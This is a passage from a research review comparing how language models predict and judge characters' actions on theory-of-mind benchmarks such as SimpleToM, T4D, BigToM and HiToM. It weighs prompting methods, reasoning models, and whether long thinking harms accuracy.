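|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.9 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |

The averages include the default score on mental-state questions. Claude's judgment score improves most, by 18.7 points over the directed prompt alone. Gu and colleagues found this combination through an extensive search, so the figures may be slightly too high, but the search could hardly explain gains this large. The results also suggest that the test is sound, because three models from different developers would be unlikely to agree with its official answers this often if many of those answers were wrong.

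### From least help to most

GPT-4o's scores show how much difference each kind of help makes.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Reasons in writing | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| System prompt that mentions mental states | No | 47.3 | 14.9 |
| Plain step-by-step prompt | Yes | 62.8 | 39.2 |
| System prompt that mentions awareness | No | 68.6 | 20.5 |
| Belief reminder | No | 82.8 | 42.2 |
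| Directed step-by-step prompt | Yes | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Directed prompt and belief reminder | Yes | 93.5 | 94.7 |

The vague system prompt has no effect, but behavior scores then rise fairly steadily as the models get more help. Judgment scores stay below 50% until the directed prompt, with which GPT-4o scores more than twice as high as it does with the reminder. With the most help, GPT-4o's behavior and judgment scores come within about two points of its 95.6% on mental-state questions, closing 95% of the behavior gap and 99% of the judgment gap.

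The order is different for other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better with the reminder than with the directed prompt on both behavior and judgment questions. Llama-3.1-405B does slightly better with the reminder on behavior (89.5% versus 87.5%) but far worse on judgment (25.8% versus 79.9%).

Written reasoning also makes answers much longer. A bare answer takes about two tokens. With the directed prompt, an answer to a behavior question averages 230 tokens for GPT-4o, 289 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 298 for Llama-3.1-405B, more than a hundred times as many. With the reminder, the model answers two questions instead of one, but the two answers together take only about four tokens.

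On behavior questions, Claude scores 96.9% with the reminder and 92.7% with the directed prompt, which uses more tokens. Using both also gives 96.9%. The extra tokens are more worthwhile on judgment questions, where adding the directed prompt to the reminder raises Claude's score from 84.1% to 96.5%.

### A fragile patch or a lapse of attention

Despite these gains, Gu and colleagues call the reminder and similar interventions "fragile band-aids with limited scope" and take the need for such specific guidance as evidence that the models themselves are fragile. Their results support this view. Without one sentence of the directed prompt, GPT-4o's score falls by 25 points on behavior and 48 on judgment. As with the reminder, the person who adds that sentence must already know that awareness matters.

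But that sentence doesn't mention Emily's neighbor or the snake, so the model still has to work out whose knowledge matters, what that person could have perceived, and what they would do as a result. A model that couldn't make these inferences would gain little from being told to think carefully about awareness. On this reading, the large models can make them but often don't start, which is a failure of attention.

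Chung and colleagues found some support for this view when they tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text, on 200 SimpleToM behavior questions. Jev got 65.0% right by default. Adding the mental-state question to the prompt without an answer raised this to 80.5%, and including Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from the question alone.

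They repeated the experiment on four other models of this kind, adding 200 questions from another benchmark, BigToM. Three of the four did slightly worse when the prompt included the question. Drawing attention to a belief seems to help only if a model can do the rest of the reasoning.

Attention to what a person knows explains the behavior results better than the judgment results. On judgment, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B need written reasoning as well as a reminder to consider what the person is aware of. Claude made its mistake about the spider bite after raising the question of what the coworker knew, so inattention can't explain that mistake either.

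Some of the success may also come from the model assuming that characters are ignorant, as may have happened with the specific system prompt. In the snake story, GPT-4o never mentioned that the neighbor couldn't see into the toolbox. It relied on the story not saying that the neighbor knows about the snake. Assuming ignorance would work well on SimpleToM, because the questions always concern a character who doesn't know the hidden fact.

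A lack of attention alone would be a serious gap. Wagner and colleagues treat the decision to consider another mind as part of theory of mind, and they argue that techniques for theory-of-mind tasks leave that decision untested because they assume the task requires such reasoning. The directed prompt also leaves it untested. It shows that a model can reason about the neighbor's knowledge when told to, but not whether it can recognize without being told when that knowledge matters.

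## Prompts that prescribe a perspective-taking procedure

The awareness-directed prompt specifies what a model should think about but not the order of its inferences. Other researchers have specified that order, either with a form the model fills in or with a small program that calls the model several times. One of these procedures came from an experiment that found a similar gap a year before SimpleToM did.

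### Choosing whom to help

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) starts from ToMi, an older benchmark of Sally-Anne stories built from templates. In one story, William and Isla are in a closet with an eggplant in an envelope. Isla leaves, and William moves the eggplant to a bucket. The test question is where Isla will look for the eggplant.

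Zhou and colleagues kept the story but added that William and Isla both plan to use the eggplant soon. They then asked the model, in the role of a helpful assistant, who "would most benefit from receiving helpful information." The options were every character in the story and "none of the above." The right answer is Isla, because she would look in the envelope. William also plans to use the eggplant, so a model can't find the answer just by picking the person who wants it.

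The team converted about 500 stories this way and called the task Thinking for Doing (T4D). The model has to choose its own action based on what someone else believes, so T4D is also a simple test of strategic use.

| | ToMi, % correct | T4D, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 50 |
| PaLM 2, large (Google) | 87 | 30 |
| PaLM 2, small (Google) | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 15 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 26 |
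| People | 100 | 90 |

The human score on T4D is strict because it counts a story only if at least 19 of 20 untrained raters agreed on the answer. At least 17 agreed on every story. T4D also has more answer options than ToMi, which explains part of the models' drop but not most of it. GPT-4's score is 86% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on ToMi, but only 32% on T4D.

ToMi's question is technically also about an action, what Isla will do. But it names Isla and points to the eggplant's location, which indicates whose belief matters and what the belief is about. T4D's question doesn't provide either piece of information.

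The researchers tried three hints to find out which missing piece caused the failures. The first gave the place where the mistaken character would look, much like a belief reminder that is always correct. The second indicated only that the helpful information was about an item's location. Both raised scores considerably, while the third, which specified the room the containers were in, did little. Because the second hint contains nothing about anyone's beliefs, models that improved with it could evidently work out Isla's mistake once they knew what kind of information to consider. This fits the idea that they fail by default from a lack of attention.

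### Foresee and Reflect

Zhou and colleagues then wrote a prompt that would lead models to the relevant inference without a hint. They called it Foresee and Reflect. Its input is the story, the question and the options, and the model fills in a form in a single reply:

1. For each character, predict what that person is likely to do.
2. List up to three challenges the person might face.
3. For each challenge, answer the question "Can I help with it now by providing information?"
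4. Reason over all of these entries and choose an option.

In a good entry for Isla, the model would predict that she will fetch the eggplant and may look in the wrong place, and would note that the assistant can tell her about the bucket.

The form never mentions beliefs, knowledge or awareness, so the model has to infer that Isla doesn't know about the move. But the designers supplied a lot of other guidance by having the model consider every character, look ahead to what each will need, and think of information as a way to help. The third step nearly restates the T4D question.

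With this prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71%, which closed about half the gap to its ToMi score. The other three models gained between 12 and 18 points. Asking the models to think step by step helped little. Two more elaborate prompts, which had the model either imagine a panel of experts or ask itself follow-up questions, also helped little. *Self-Discover* (2024) also reports that GPT-4 scored only about 50% on T4D with step-by-step reasoning.

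The team removed or replaced parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the prompt | GPT-4, % correct on T4D |
|---|---|
| No procedure | 50.2 |
| Reflect only | 53.2 |
| Foresee only | 59.7 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 71.4 |
| Foresee and Reflect, with irrelevant predictions inserted | 42.0 |

The two parts add 3.0 and 9.5 points separately and 21.2 together. A prediction about Isla seems to be most useful when the model then reasons about whether it can do anything in response. In the last row, the researchers wrote groundless predictions themselves, for example that a character would go to the bedroom to sleep. GPT-4 then did worse than with no procedure, which shows that its answers depend on the predictions in the form.

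Zhou and colleagues also changed the structure of the stories, using 100 stories of each new type. When three characters were involved in moving an item, GPT-4 got 95% right with Foresee and Reflect and at most 60% with the other prompts. When the item moved among four containers, it got 100% right with Foresee and Reflect and at most 79% with the other prompts.

GPT-4 did worse on stories with two rooms and two items, scoring 56% with Foresee and Reflect and 71% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In these stories, Alexander is wrong about where the plum is and Lucas is wrong about where the strawberry is, but both plan to use only the plum. The Foresee and Reflect prompt asks about several possible challenges for each person, so GPT-4 may have counted Lucas's mistake about the strawberry as a reason to help him. The team did not test this explanation.

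The procedure also carried over to a small set of 20 stories in which somebody makes a tactless remark and the model has to choose whom to comfort. GPT-4 got 76% right with it, far more than the 31% it got by default and the 43% it got with the best alternative.

Zhou and colleagues never released T4D. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) rebuilt a public version from ToMi, so later scores on "T4D" may come from slightly different stories. In the original *Self-Discover*, the model does part of the prompt designer's work. It picks from a list of general reasoning techniques, adapts them to the task, and writes its own template before filling it in.

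### Hiding what the character does not know

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, took a different approach with a method they call SimToM. It draws on simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position and reasoning from there. The input is a story, a character's name and a question, and the method calls the model twice:

1. The model reads the whole story and outputs only the events that the character knows about.
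2. In a new prompt, the model sees only this shortened story. The prompt tells the model that it is the character and asks the question.

SimToM helps a model avoid inferring actions from beliefs more than it helps the model make that inference. In the story about Mary, SimToM's first step should delete the sentence about moldy chips. The second step would then show the model only a shopper who walks to the cashier with a can of Pringles. The model would just have to predict what shoppers do, rather than infer from Mary's ignorance that she will pay.

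Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on ToMi and on BigToM, a benchmark of more natural everyday stories that GPT-4 helped write. BigToM has separate questions about beliefs and actions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in false-belief stories, with 200 questions in each row.

| Model and question | Default | Step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, belief | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.0 |
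| GPT-3.5, action | 12.5 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, belief | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4, action | 79.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

GPT-3.5 has a gap of 57 points by default. SimToM closes 89% of it, and step-by-step reasoning closes 50%. For GPT-4, SimToM closes 55% of the gap and step-by-step reasoning closes about 43%, but the difference between their scores of 87.5% and 90.0% is well within the margin of error. GPT-4 also did slightly worse on belief questions with SimToM, so the filter offers the stronger model little advantage over ordinary reasoning.

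Further tests with GPT-3.5 suggest that hiding part of the story matters. The model scored 70.5% overall on BigToM's false-belief questions with SimToM, but 50.8% when a single prompt asked for both steps, which left the full story in view. Wilf and colleagues also tried two calls in which the first asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model then scored only 37.3%, so the second call alone doesn't explain the benefit.

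When four paid annotators did the filtering instead, the score rose to 96.0%. Most of GPT-3.5's remaining errors therefore came from deleting or keeping the wrong sentences. But the annotators had also done the part of the task that requires tracking what someone knows, which left GPT-3.5 with something close to reading comprehension.

### How much the filtering prompt gives away

The SimToM prompts that Wilf and colleagues used are closely fitted to the two benchmarks, BigToM and ToMi. Their program finds the character's name by position, taking the first word of a BigToM story or the third word of a ToMi question. The ToMi prompt also lists rules, such as that characters know what happens in a room while they are there but not after they leave.

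For BigToM, the prompt tells the model that the story contains an unexpected event and asks it to check whether the last sentence says that the character notices, sees or realizes it. If not, the model should keep only the sentences before the event. This procedure closely matches how BigToM's stories are built. It wouldn't transfer to SimpleToM, where the stories avoid such verbs. In SimpleToM's story about moldy chips, the chips appear in the first sentence, so keeping only what comes before them would leave an empty story.

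Wilf and colleagues' detailed results suggest that adding the ToMi rules to ordinary prompts affected scores, although they concluded that it made no difference. With step-by-step reasoning, the rules raised GPT-3.5's score on false-belief questions from 34.0% to 78.8%, close to SimToM's 81.0%, but lowered its score on true-belief questions from 77.5% to 48.0%. The rules may have made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer as if characters didn't know things, whether or not they did. GPT-4's results are better evidence for filtering, because it scored higher with SimToM than with step-by-step reasoning on both false beliefs (87.8% versus 74.3%) and true ones (81.8% versus 61.8%).

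Several later methods elaborate on the same idea. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) review two of them in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. PercepToM first has the model identify who perceived each piece of information. TimeToM adds a timeline to the story and records what each character knows at each point. They point out that an error in the first step carries through to the answer because no later step corrects it, and that most of these strategies target questions about beliefs.

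Saxena and colleagues tested SimToM on SimpleToM with three smaller models, and the belief reminder beat it for all three. Across their four benchmarks, SimToM was the best prompt in only one of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. That was Qwen-2.5-7B on OpenToM, where SimToM raised the score from 40.5% to 45.6% and combining it with weight updates added about another point. SimToM may do worse on SimpleToM partly because the answer options still mention the moldy chips after the model has deleted them from the story.

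### Stating the ignorance instead

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, argue that hiding events forces a model into a rigid output format, which makes it reason worse and sometimes delete the wrong event. They instead leave the story intact and prompt the model to write down what the character does and does not know, then think step by step. A second prompt extracts the answer. This resembles the awareness-directed prompt but covers one character instead of everyone in the story.

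In Jeon and Lee's tests, GPT-3.5 answered 86.0% of BigToM's false-belief questions correctly with PICTURE and 70.4% with SimToM. GPT-4o scored 96.5% and 91.5%. The gap was larger on FANToM's false-belief questions, where GPT-3.5 scored 58.1% with PICTURE but 27.0% with SimToM, well below the 49.1% it reached with plain step-by-step reasoning. The main results combine BigToM's belief and action questions, so they don't show how much of the gain is on actions.

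Keeping the story intact is also better when the model has to act. To help Isla, an assistant needs to know both that she expects the eggplant in the envelope and that it is actually in the bucket. If the assistant saw only what Isla knows, it could not tell that she needs help. Hiding the restaurant complaints from Matt's assistant would likewise leave it with no reason to warn him.

### Keeping several hypotheses about a mind

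A filter commits the model to one account of what a character knows. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, designed a method called thought tracing that keeps four accounts and revises them as the character acts. It follows Bayesian theory of mind, which treats understanding a person as working out which beliefs and goals would make their actions likely. The input is a text and the name of one person in it. The language model carries out each of these steps, apart from the arithmetic:

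1. Divide the text into moments. For each moment $t$, record the state of the world $s_t$, the person's action $a_t$, if any, and what the person perceived, $p_t$.
2. Write four hypotheses about what the person is thinking and give each a weight of 1/4.
3. At each new moment, update every hypothesis in light of what the person has perceived and done.
4. If the person acted, rate how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, and set the weights accordingly.
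5. If one or two hypotheses hold most of the weight, draw four new ones from the current set in proportion to their weights. If the hypotheses have become too similar, paraphrase them.
6. Summarize the weighted hypotheses for each moment and insert the summaries into the text.

The output is the original text annotated with the person's probable thoughts, which the model then reads before it answers a question. In symbols, the third step draws hypothesis $i$ from the language model $p_\theta$,

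$$h_t^{(i)} \sim p_\theta\left(h_t \mid h_{t-1}^{(i)}, (s,a,p)_{1:t}\right)$$

and the fourth step sets its weight to

$$w_t^{(i)} = \frac{p_\theta\left(a_t \mid h_t^{(i)}, (s,a,p)_{1:t-1}, s_t, p_t\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_\theta\left(a_t \mid h_t^{(j)}, (s,a,p)_{1:t-1}, s_t, p_t\right)}$$

The model estimates each likelihood by choosing one of six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)." Suppose David is searching a house and opens the stove. If this is very likely under one hypothesis (a score of 0.9) and very unlikely under the other three (0.1 each), the first gets a weight of 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75 and the others get about 0.08 each.

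Here the new weight replaces the old one, whereas a textbook version of this algorithm would multiply the old weight by the new likelihood. Evidence from David's earlier actions therefore remains only in the wording of the hypotheses and in which of them were kept in the last redraw.

The fourth step resembles a behavior question with a belief reminder. However, the method uses the model's judgments to infer beliefs from actions, while SimpleToM's behavior question requires the model to predict actions from beliefs.

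The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4o answered correctly on four benchmarks. The first is a reworded version of ToMi. MMToM-QA is about people searching for things at home.

| Benchmark | Default | Step by step | Thought tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded ToMi | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| BigToM | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FANToM, strict score | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
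| MMToM-QA | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |

These gains are notable because the tracing step is given only the name of the person to follow, not the question, so its notes can't be tailored to what the benchmark asks. The benefit is less consistent for other models. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.0% to 44.0% on MMToM-QA with tracing alone.

Most of the improvement seems to come from a simple part of the algorithm, repeatedly asking what the person could perceive and recording the answer. When Kim and colleagues removed this step, GPT-4o's score fell by 16.2 points on the reworded ToMi and 17.0 on FANToM. Weighting the hypotheses is the most distinctive part of the method, but it contributes much less. When they gave all hypotheses equal weight throughout, the score fell by 4.2 points on ToMi and not at all on FANToM.

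Tracing also made all four models tested on MMToM-QA worse at answering questions about what a person wanted, though it improved their answers about beliefs. The models often guessed that the person was looking for an object he kept coming across, although someone who sees an object and keeps searching is probably looking for something else. This would be a serious problem for predicting actions, which depend on goals as well as beliefs.

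None of these results shows whether tracing narrows the explicit-to-applied gap. BigToM is the only one of the four benchmarks with separate questions about beliefs and actions, but Kim and colleagues report a single score for both. GPT-4o scored 98% on BigToM by default, so it had almost no room to improve.

### Fixing only the first sentence

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, prescribe much less. They use prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it. The reply begins "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes," with the name of whichever character the question is about. This sets a perspective but leaves the rest of the reasoning to the model.

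The researchers tested this on ToMATO, a set of conversations, and ToMBench, a set of stories. Both have four-option questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The table gives average scores for questions about what one person thinks or feels.

| Model and benchmark | Default | Prefilled "Let's think step-by-step" | Prefilled "Let's put ourselves in …" |
|---|---|---|---|
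| Llama 3 8B, ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B, ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 |

A perspective-taking opening raises Llama 3 8B's score on ToMATO by 12.6 points, but a generic opening raises it by 9.1. For the other two models, the generic opening lowers scores and the perspective-taking one raises them by about two or three points. These gains are modest, but the designer only has to write one sentence.

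The same sentence works less well as an instruction at the end of the prompt. Llama 3 8B then scored 51.6% on ToMATO, below its default score. The prompt also required a strict answer format, which may have discouraged the model from reasoning unless its reply already began with the sentence. OpenAI's models don't allow prefilling, so Shinoda and colleagues could test their method only on the three open models.

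They also asked GPT-4o mini to judge which opening led to reasoning that better explained the final answer. For Llama 3 8B on ToMATO, GPT-4o mini preferred the perspective-taking version in 18% of cases and the generic one in 14%, and called the rest ties. This small difference is weak evidence for their suggestion that more faithful reasoning explains the gains.

All of the questions ask the model to name a mental state, so these results, too, leave the explicit-to-applied gap untested.

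Accuracy depended heavily on naming the character. When the opening referred to "others' shoes" instead, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 29.4% on ToMATO and from 63.2% to 43.0% on ToMBench. SimToM and thought tracing also start from a name that the researchers supply. The name adds little information when the question is what Mary will do next, but Matt's assistant would have to work out whom to think about. Foresee and Reflect comes closest to leaving that to the model, since it has the model consider every character in turn, which is practical in a story with two or three people.

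## Models trained to reason, and how much thinking helps

The directed prompt works because a person has told the model what to think about, but a reasoning model has to decide that for itself. Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. If this training teaches a general habit of working out what a question depends on, a reasoning model should consider, without any hint, whether Mary knows about the mold.

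Gu and colleagues tested six reasoning models on SimpleToM with no reminder and no instruction to think. The last row of the table shows GPT-4.5-preview, which had the best average of the ordinary models.

| Model | Version from | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 87.8 | 44.8 | 27.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
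| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.5-preview (ordinary) | February 2025 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |

By default, o1-preview predicts behavior better than any other model. Its gap on behavior is 11.5 points, compared with 30.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's R1 has the best judgment score, and it and o1-preview are the only reasoning models above chance on judgment. GPT-5 answers 98.5% of the mental-state questions correctly but calls 60% of the innocent actions unreasonable.

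The other four reasoning models do no better on behavior than GPT-4.5-preview. The score for o3-mini is about the same, GPT-5's is slightly lower, and those of o1 and o1-mini are 9 and 23 points lower. On judgment, all the reasoning models except o1-mini beat GPT-4.5-preview by at least five points, and R1 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4.5-preview.

A model that correctly predicts an action can still misjudge it. In at least 24.6% of the stories, o1-preview correctly predicts what the character will do and then calls that action unreasonable. R1 may be more consistent, since its scores for predicting behavior and judging it are only eight points apart.

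Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI released o1-preview as an early version of o1, but the finished o1 scored 25 points lower than the preview on behavior and 27 points lower on judgment. GPT-5, released eleven months after o1-preview, recovered less than a third of the loss. OpenAI has not published enough about how these models differ to explain the drop.

One possibility is that o1 thinks less than o1-preview did. OpenAI lets users set how much effort a reasoning model puts into its thinking, so Gu and colleagues also ran o1 at high effort. Its behavior score rose from 58.8% to 60.2% and its judgment score from 32.5% to 33.3%, both well within the margins of error. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the setting allows more thinking without forcing it, and o1 may still think only briefly about a two-sentence story.

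### What these comparisons leave open

We can't attribute all of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o to reasoning training, because the two models may also differ in size, original training data and much else. Comparing R1 with the ordinary model V3 would be better, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model, but Gu and colleagues did not test V3. No pair of models in their table isolates the effect of reasoning training.

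The table also can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the thinking it leads to, since each reasoning model had both. Saxena and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, without letting it think first, because they compared the probabilities of the answer options. It got 3.1% of the judgment questions right. Its overall average implies that it got at least 69% on behavior, so it didn't fail at everything. Reasoning training evidently doesn't make a model judge well without thinking first, though it may add to the underlying ability.

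GPT-5 came out fifteen months after GPT-4o, but its scores are statistically the same as those of GPT-4o with the plain step-by-step prompt (62.8% and 39.2%). With the directed prompt, GPT-4o did better than every reasoning model on both questions.

This resemblance suggests that GPT-5, like GPT-4o in the snake story, fails because its reasoning leaves out what the character knows. This is still a guess, because OpenAI hides the chain of thought.

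o1-preview's shortcomings clearly don't come from reasoning too briefly. It averaged 536 tokens on a behavior question and 605 on a judgment question, about twice as many as the ordinary models used with the directed prompt. It even used 486 tokens on the mental-state question, which GPT-4o answers just as accurately in about two.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought may contain backtracking and self-questioning, which would partly replace a human hint. If o1-preview's reasoning includes the question of whether Mary could have seen the mold, it in effect contains the directed prompt. Researchers could test this on R1, because DeepSeek lets users read its reasoning. They could count the answers whose reasoning mentions what the character knows and check whether those are the correct ones. Gu and colleagues did not report such a count.

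They also left reasoning models out of their prompt experiments, partly because some of these models did not accept a system prompt. So we don't know whether one sentence about awareness would help GPT-5 as much as it helped GPT-4o. I expect it would help at least a little, but a model that already thinks before answering might gain less.

### Scores for 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published separate behavior and judgment scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest substitute is a breakdown by Chung and colleagues, whose SimpleToM totals appeared earlier. It covers their 297 stories and combines behavior and judgment into one applied score.

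| Model | Setting | Mental state | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Low effort | 87.2 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Thinking off | 90.2 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary model | 91.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary model | 89.6 | 38.0 |

GPT-5.6-Luna has a gap of 56 points, so its low total does come from the applied questions. It may have thought briefly before answering, since low effort still allows some reasoning, but it did worse on the applied questions than GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

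This is weak evidence of what a flagship model would do with thinking turned on, because Luna is a cheap model, priced close to GPT-4o-mini, and V4-Flash had its thinking turned off. We also can't compare Luna with GPT-5 across the two studies, since the same version of GPT-3.5 answered 89.6% of the mental-state questions correctly here but only 36.5% in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Saxena and colleagues, who tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, also say that the size of the gap in frontier models is an open question.

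### Longer stories and deeper beliefs

SimpleToM's stories are short, so one might expect extra thinking to help little. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Nanxu Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three harder benchmarks, HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench.

HiToM is the most demanding of these. In one of its stories, five people enter a bathroom where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase. They leave one at a time, and some of them move the pepper before they go. The easiest question asks where the pepper really is, which involves no beliefs. The hardest questions involve four levels of belief, asking where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the pepper is. Some characters in HiToM also lie to each other. The model picks from 15 containers, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

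The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Thinking models are in the right-hand column.

| Benchmark | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | GPT-4o 60.7 | o3 74.7, o4-mini 54.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 69.4 | DeepSeek-R1 54.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B 55.8 | Qwen3-8B 48.1 |
| | Qwen3-32B 58.6 | Qwen3-32B 68.0 |
| ToMATO | GPT-4o 82.2 | o3 81.7, o4-mini 79.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 78.2 | DeepSeek-R1 74.9 |
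| | Qwen3-8B 70.5 | Qwen3-8B 64.8 |
| | Qwen3-32B 73.2 | Qwen3-32B 71.4 |
| ToMBench | GPT-4o 79.7 | o3 81.8, o4-mini 80.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 76.3 | DeepSeek-R1 80.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B 67.4 | Qwen3-8B 72.9 |
| | Qwen3-32B 75.4 | Qwen3-32B 77.5 |

The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because Alibaba built these models with a switch that turns thinking on or off. Each row compares the same model under both settings, so the difference must come from the thinking rather than the training.

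Scores are higher with thinking in all five comparisons on ToMBench and lower in all five on ToMATO. On HiToM, they are higher in two and lower in three. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Gong and colleagues report V3's default HiToM score as 69.4% in their main results and 66.5% in a later experiment, and Qwen3-32B's as 58.6% and 52.5%. They don't explain these discrepancies, but whatever caused them could easily also produce a gap of three or four points between two models.

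The average HiToM score also hides a pattern that matters for Mary's story. The next table splits the scores by level of belief, with 240 questions at each level.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| o3 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
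| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100.0 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |

With one level of belief, thinking gives the higher score in all five comparisons, by 22 points for o3 over GPT-4o but by only one point for Qwen3-8B. R1 scores lower than V3 with two levels of belief and 41 points lower with four. SimpleToM tests only what one person knows, so the failures on nested beliefs are of little relevance to it.

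V3 does as well with four levels of belief as with two, which is odd because a model that worked through the beliefs one after another should make more mistakes as levels are added. V3 may be using a shortcut that works on HiToM's template stories, in which case the comparison makes R1 look worse than it is.

### Does long thinking cause the errors?

Gong and colleagues argue that reasoning models fail because they think for too long. Their first piece of evidence is that R1's wrong answers on HiToM are concentrated between about 8,000 and 10,000 characters, while its correct answers are usually much shorter.

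This pattern alone is weak evidence that longer thinking causes wrong answers. Hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones, so we would see the same pattern even if thinking were harmless or helpful. The researchers' breakdown shows that R1's long, wrong answers come mostly from questions with several levels of belief. Making R1 think less would not necessarily make it more accurate.

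Changing the amount of thinking on the same questions gives better evidence, because the questions' difficulty can't explain a change in score. When the researchers set o3 to low effort, it got 83.8% on HiToM, compared with 69.3% at high effort. Effort made almost no difference on ToMATO and ToMBench.

They also capped the thinking of open models. When a model reached the cap, they inserted the marker that ends its thoughts, which forced it to answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. On ToMATO, a cap of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 71.4% to 72.8%, close to its score without thinking.

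A more mundane explanation could account for much of this. Gong and colleagues limited every reply to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed such a limit. A token of English text averages about four characters, so the limit comes to roughly

$$2{,}048 \times 4 \approx 8{,}200 \text{ characters}$$

and nearer 10,000 if the tokens run a little longer. R1's errors cluster right there. If the limit applied to R1, many of its "errors" may be replies that ran out of room before it had chosen an answer.

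The researchers don't explain how they scored replies that were still unfinished at the limit. The natural procedure would be to mark them wrong for lacking a final answer. Long thinking would then lower the score without making the model's reasoning worse.

This would also explain why the cap helps so much. The cap both shortens the thinking and guarantees an answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Qwen3-32B's best cap on HiToM was 2,000 tokens. If its ordinary run had the 2,048-token limit, the cap removed at most 48 tokens of thinking, which is hardly enough to prevent overthinking. Any gain is much more likely to have come from the forced answer.

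The same doubt applies to the result for o3. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning toward the length of a reply, so a model at high effort could reach the length limit before it writes any answer. That would happen most often on HiToM, where the questions require the most thinking, and would barely affect the results on ToMATO and ToMBench. But we can't be sure the limit applied to o3, because the researchers don't list the models they exempted.

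Long thinking may still do harm. Gong and colleagues suggest that a model may abandon a correct first impression or gradually lose track of whose perspective it is taking, and both seem plausible. In some of the failed answers they read, the model updated a character's belief after the character had left the room. In others, it attributed its own knowledge to the character, which is the mistake ordinary models make about Mary. Gong and colleagues do not report how common each mistake was, or whether it became more frequent as the answers grew longer.

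It would help to count how many of the wrong answers contain no final choice, and to repeat the test with a limit of, say, 20,000 tokens. If R1 still did badly on nested beliefs after finishing its reasoning, the case against long thinking would be much stronger.

The firmer result so far is that some thinking helps. Qwen3-8B scored 15 points higher on HiToM with the cap in place than with thinking switched off. A step-by-step prompt raised V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%, and raised Qwen3-32B's, with thinking off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. The earlier finding that such prompts help little on HiToM came from older models.

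SimpleToM's results show no sign of overthinking either. Replies from o1-preview averaged at most about 600 tokens, far below the length at which R1 had trouble, and increasing o1's reasoning effort barely changed its scores.

### Taking away the answer options

Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often worked backwards from the answer options. A model would consider one container after another and look for a reason to choose it, instead of following the pepper from place to place. To see how much this mattered, they removed the 15 options from HiToM and had the models name the container themselves.

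| Model | With options | Without options |
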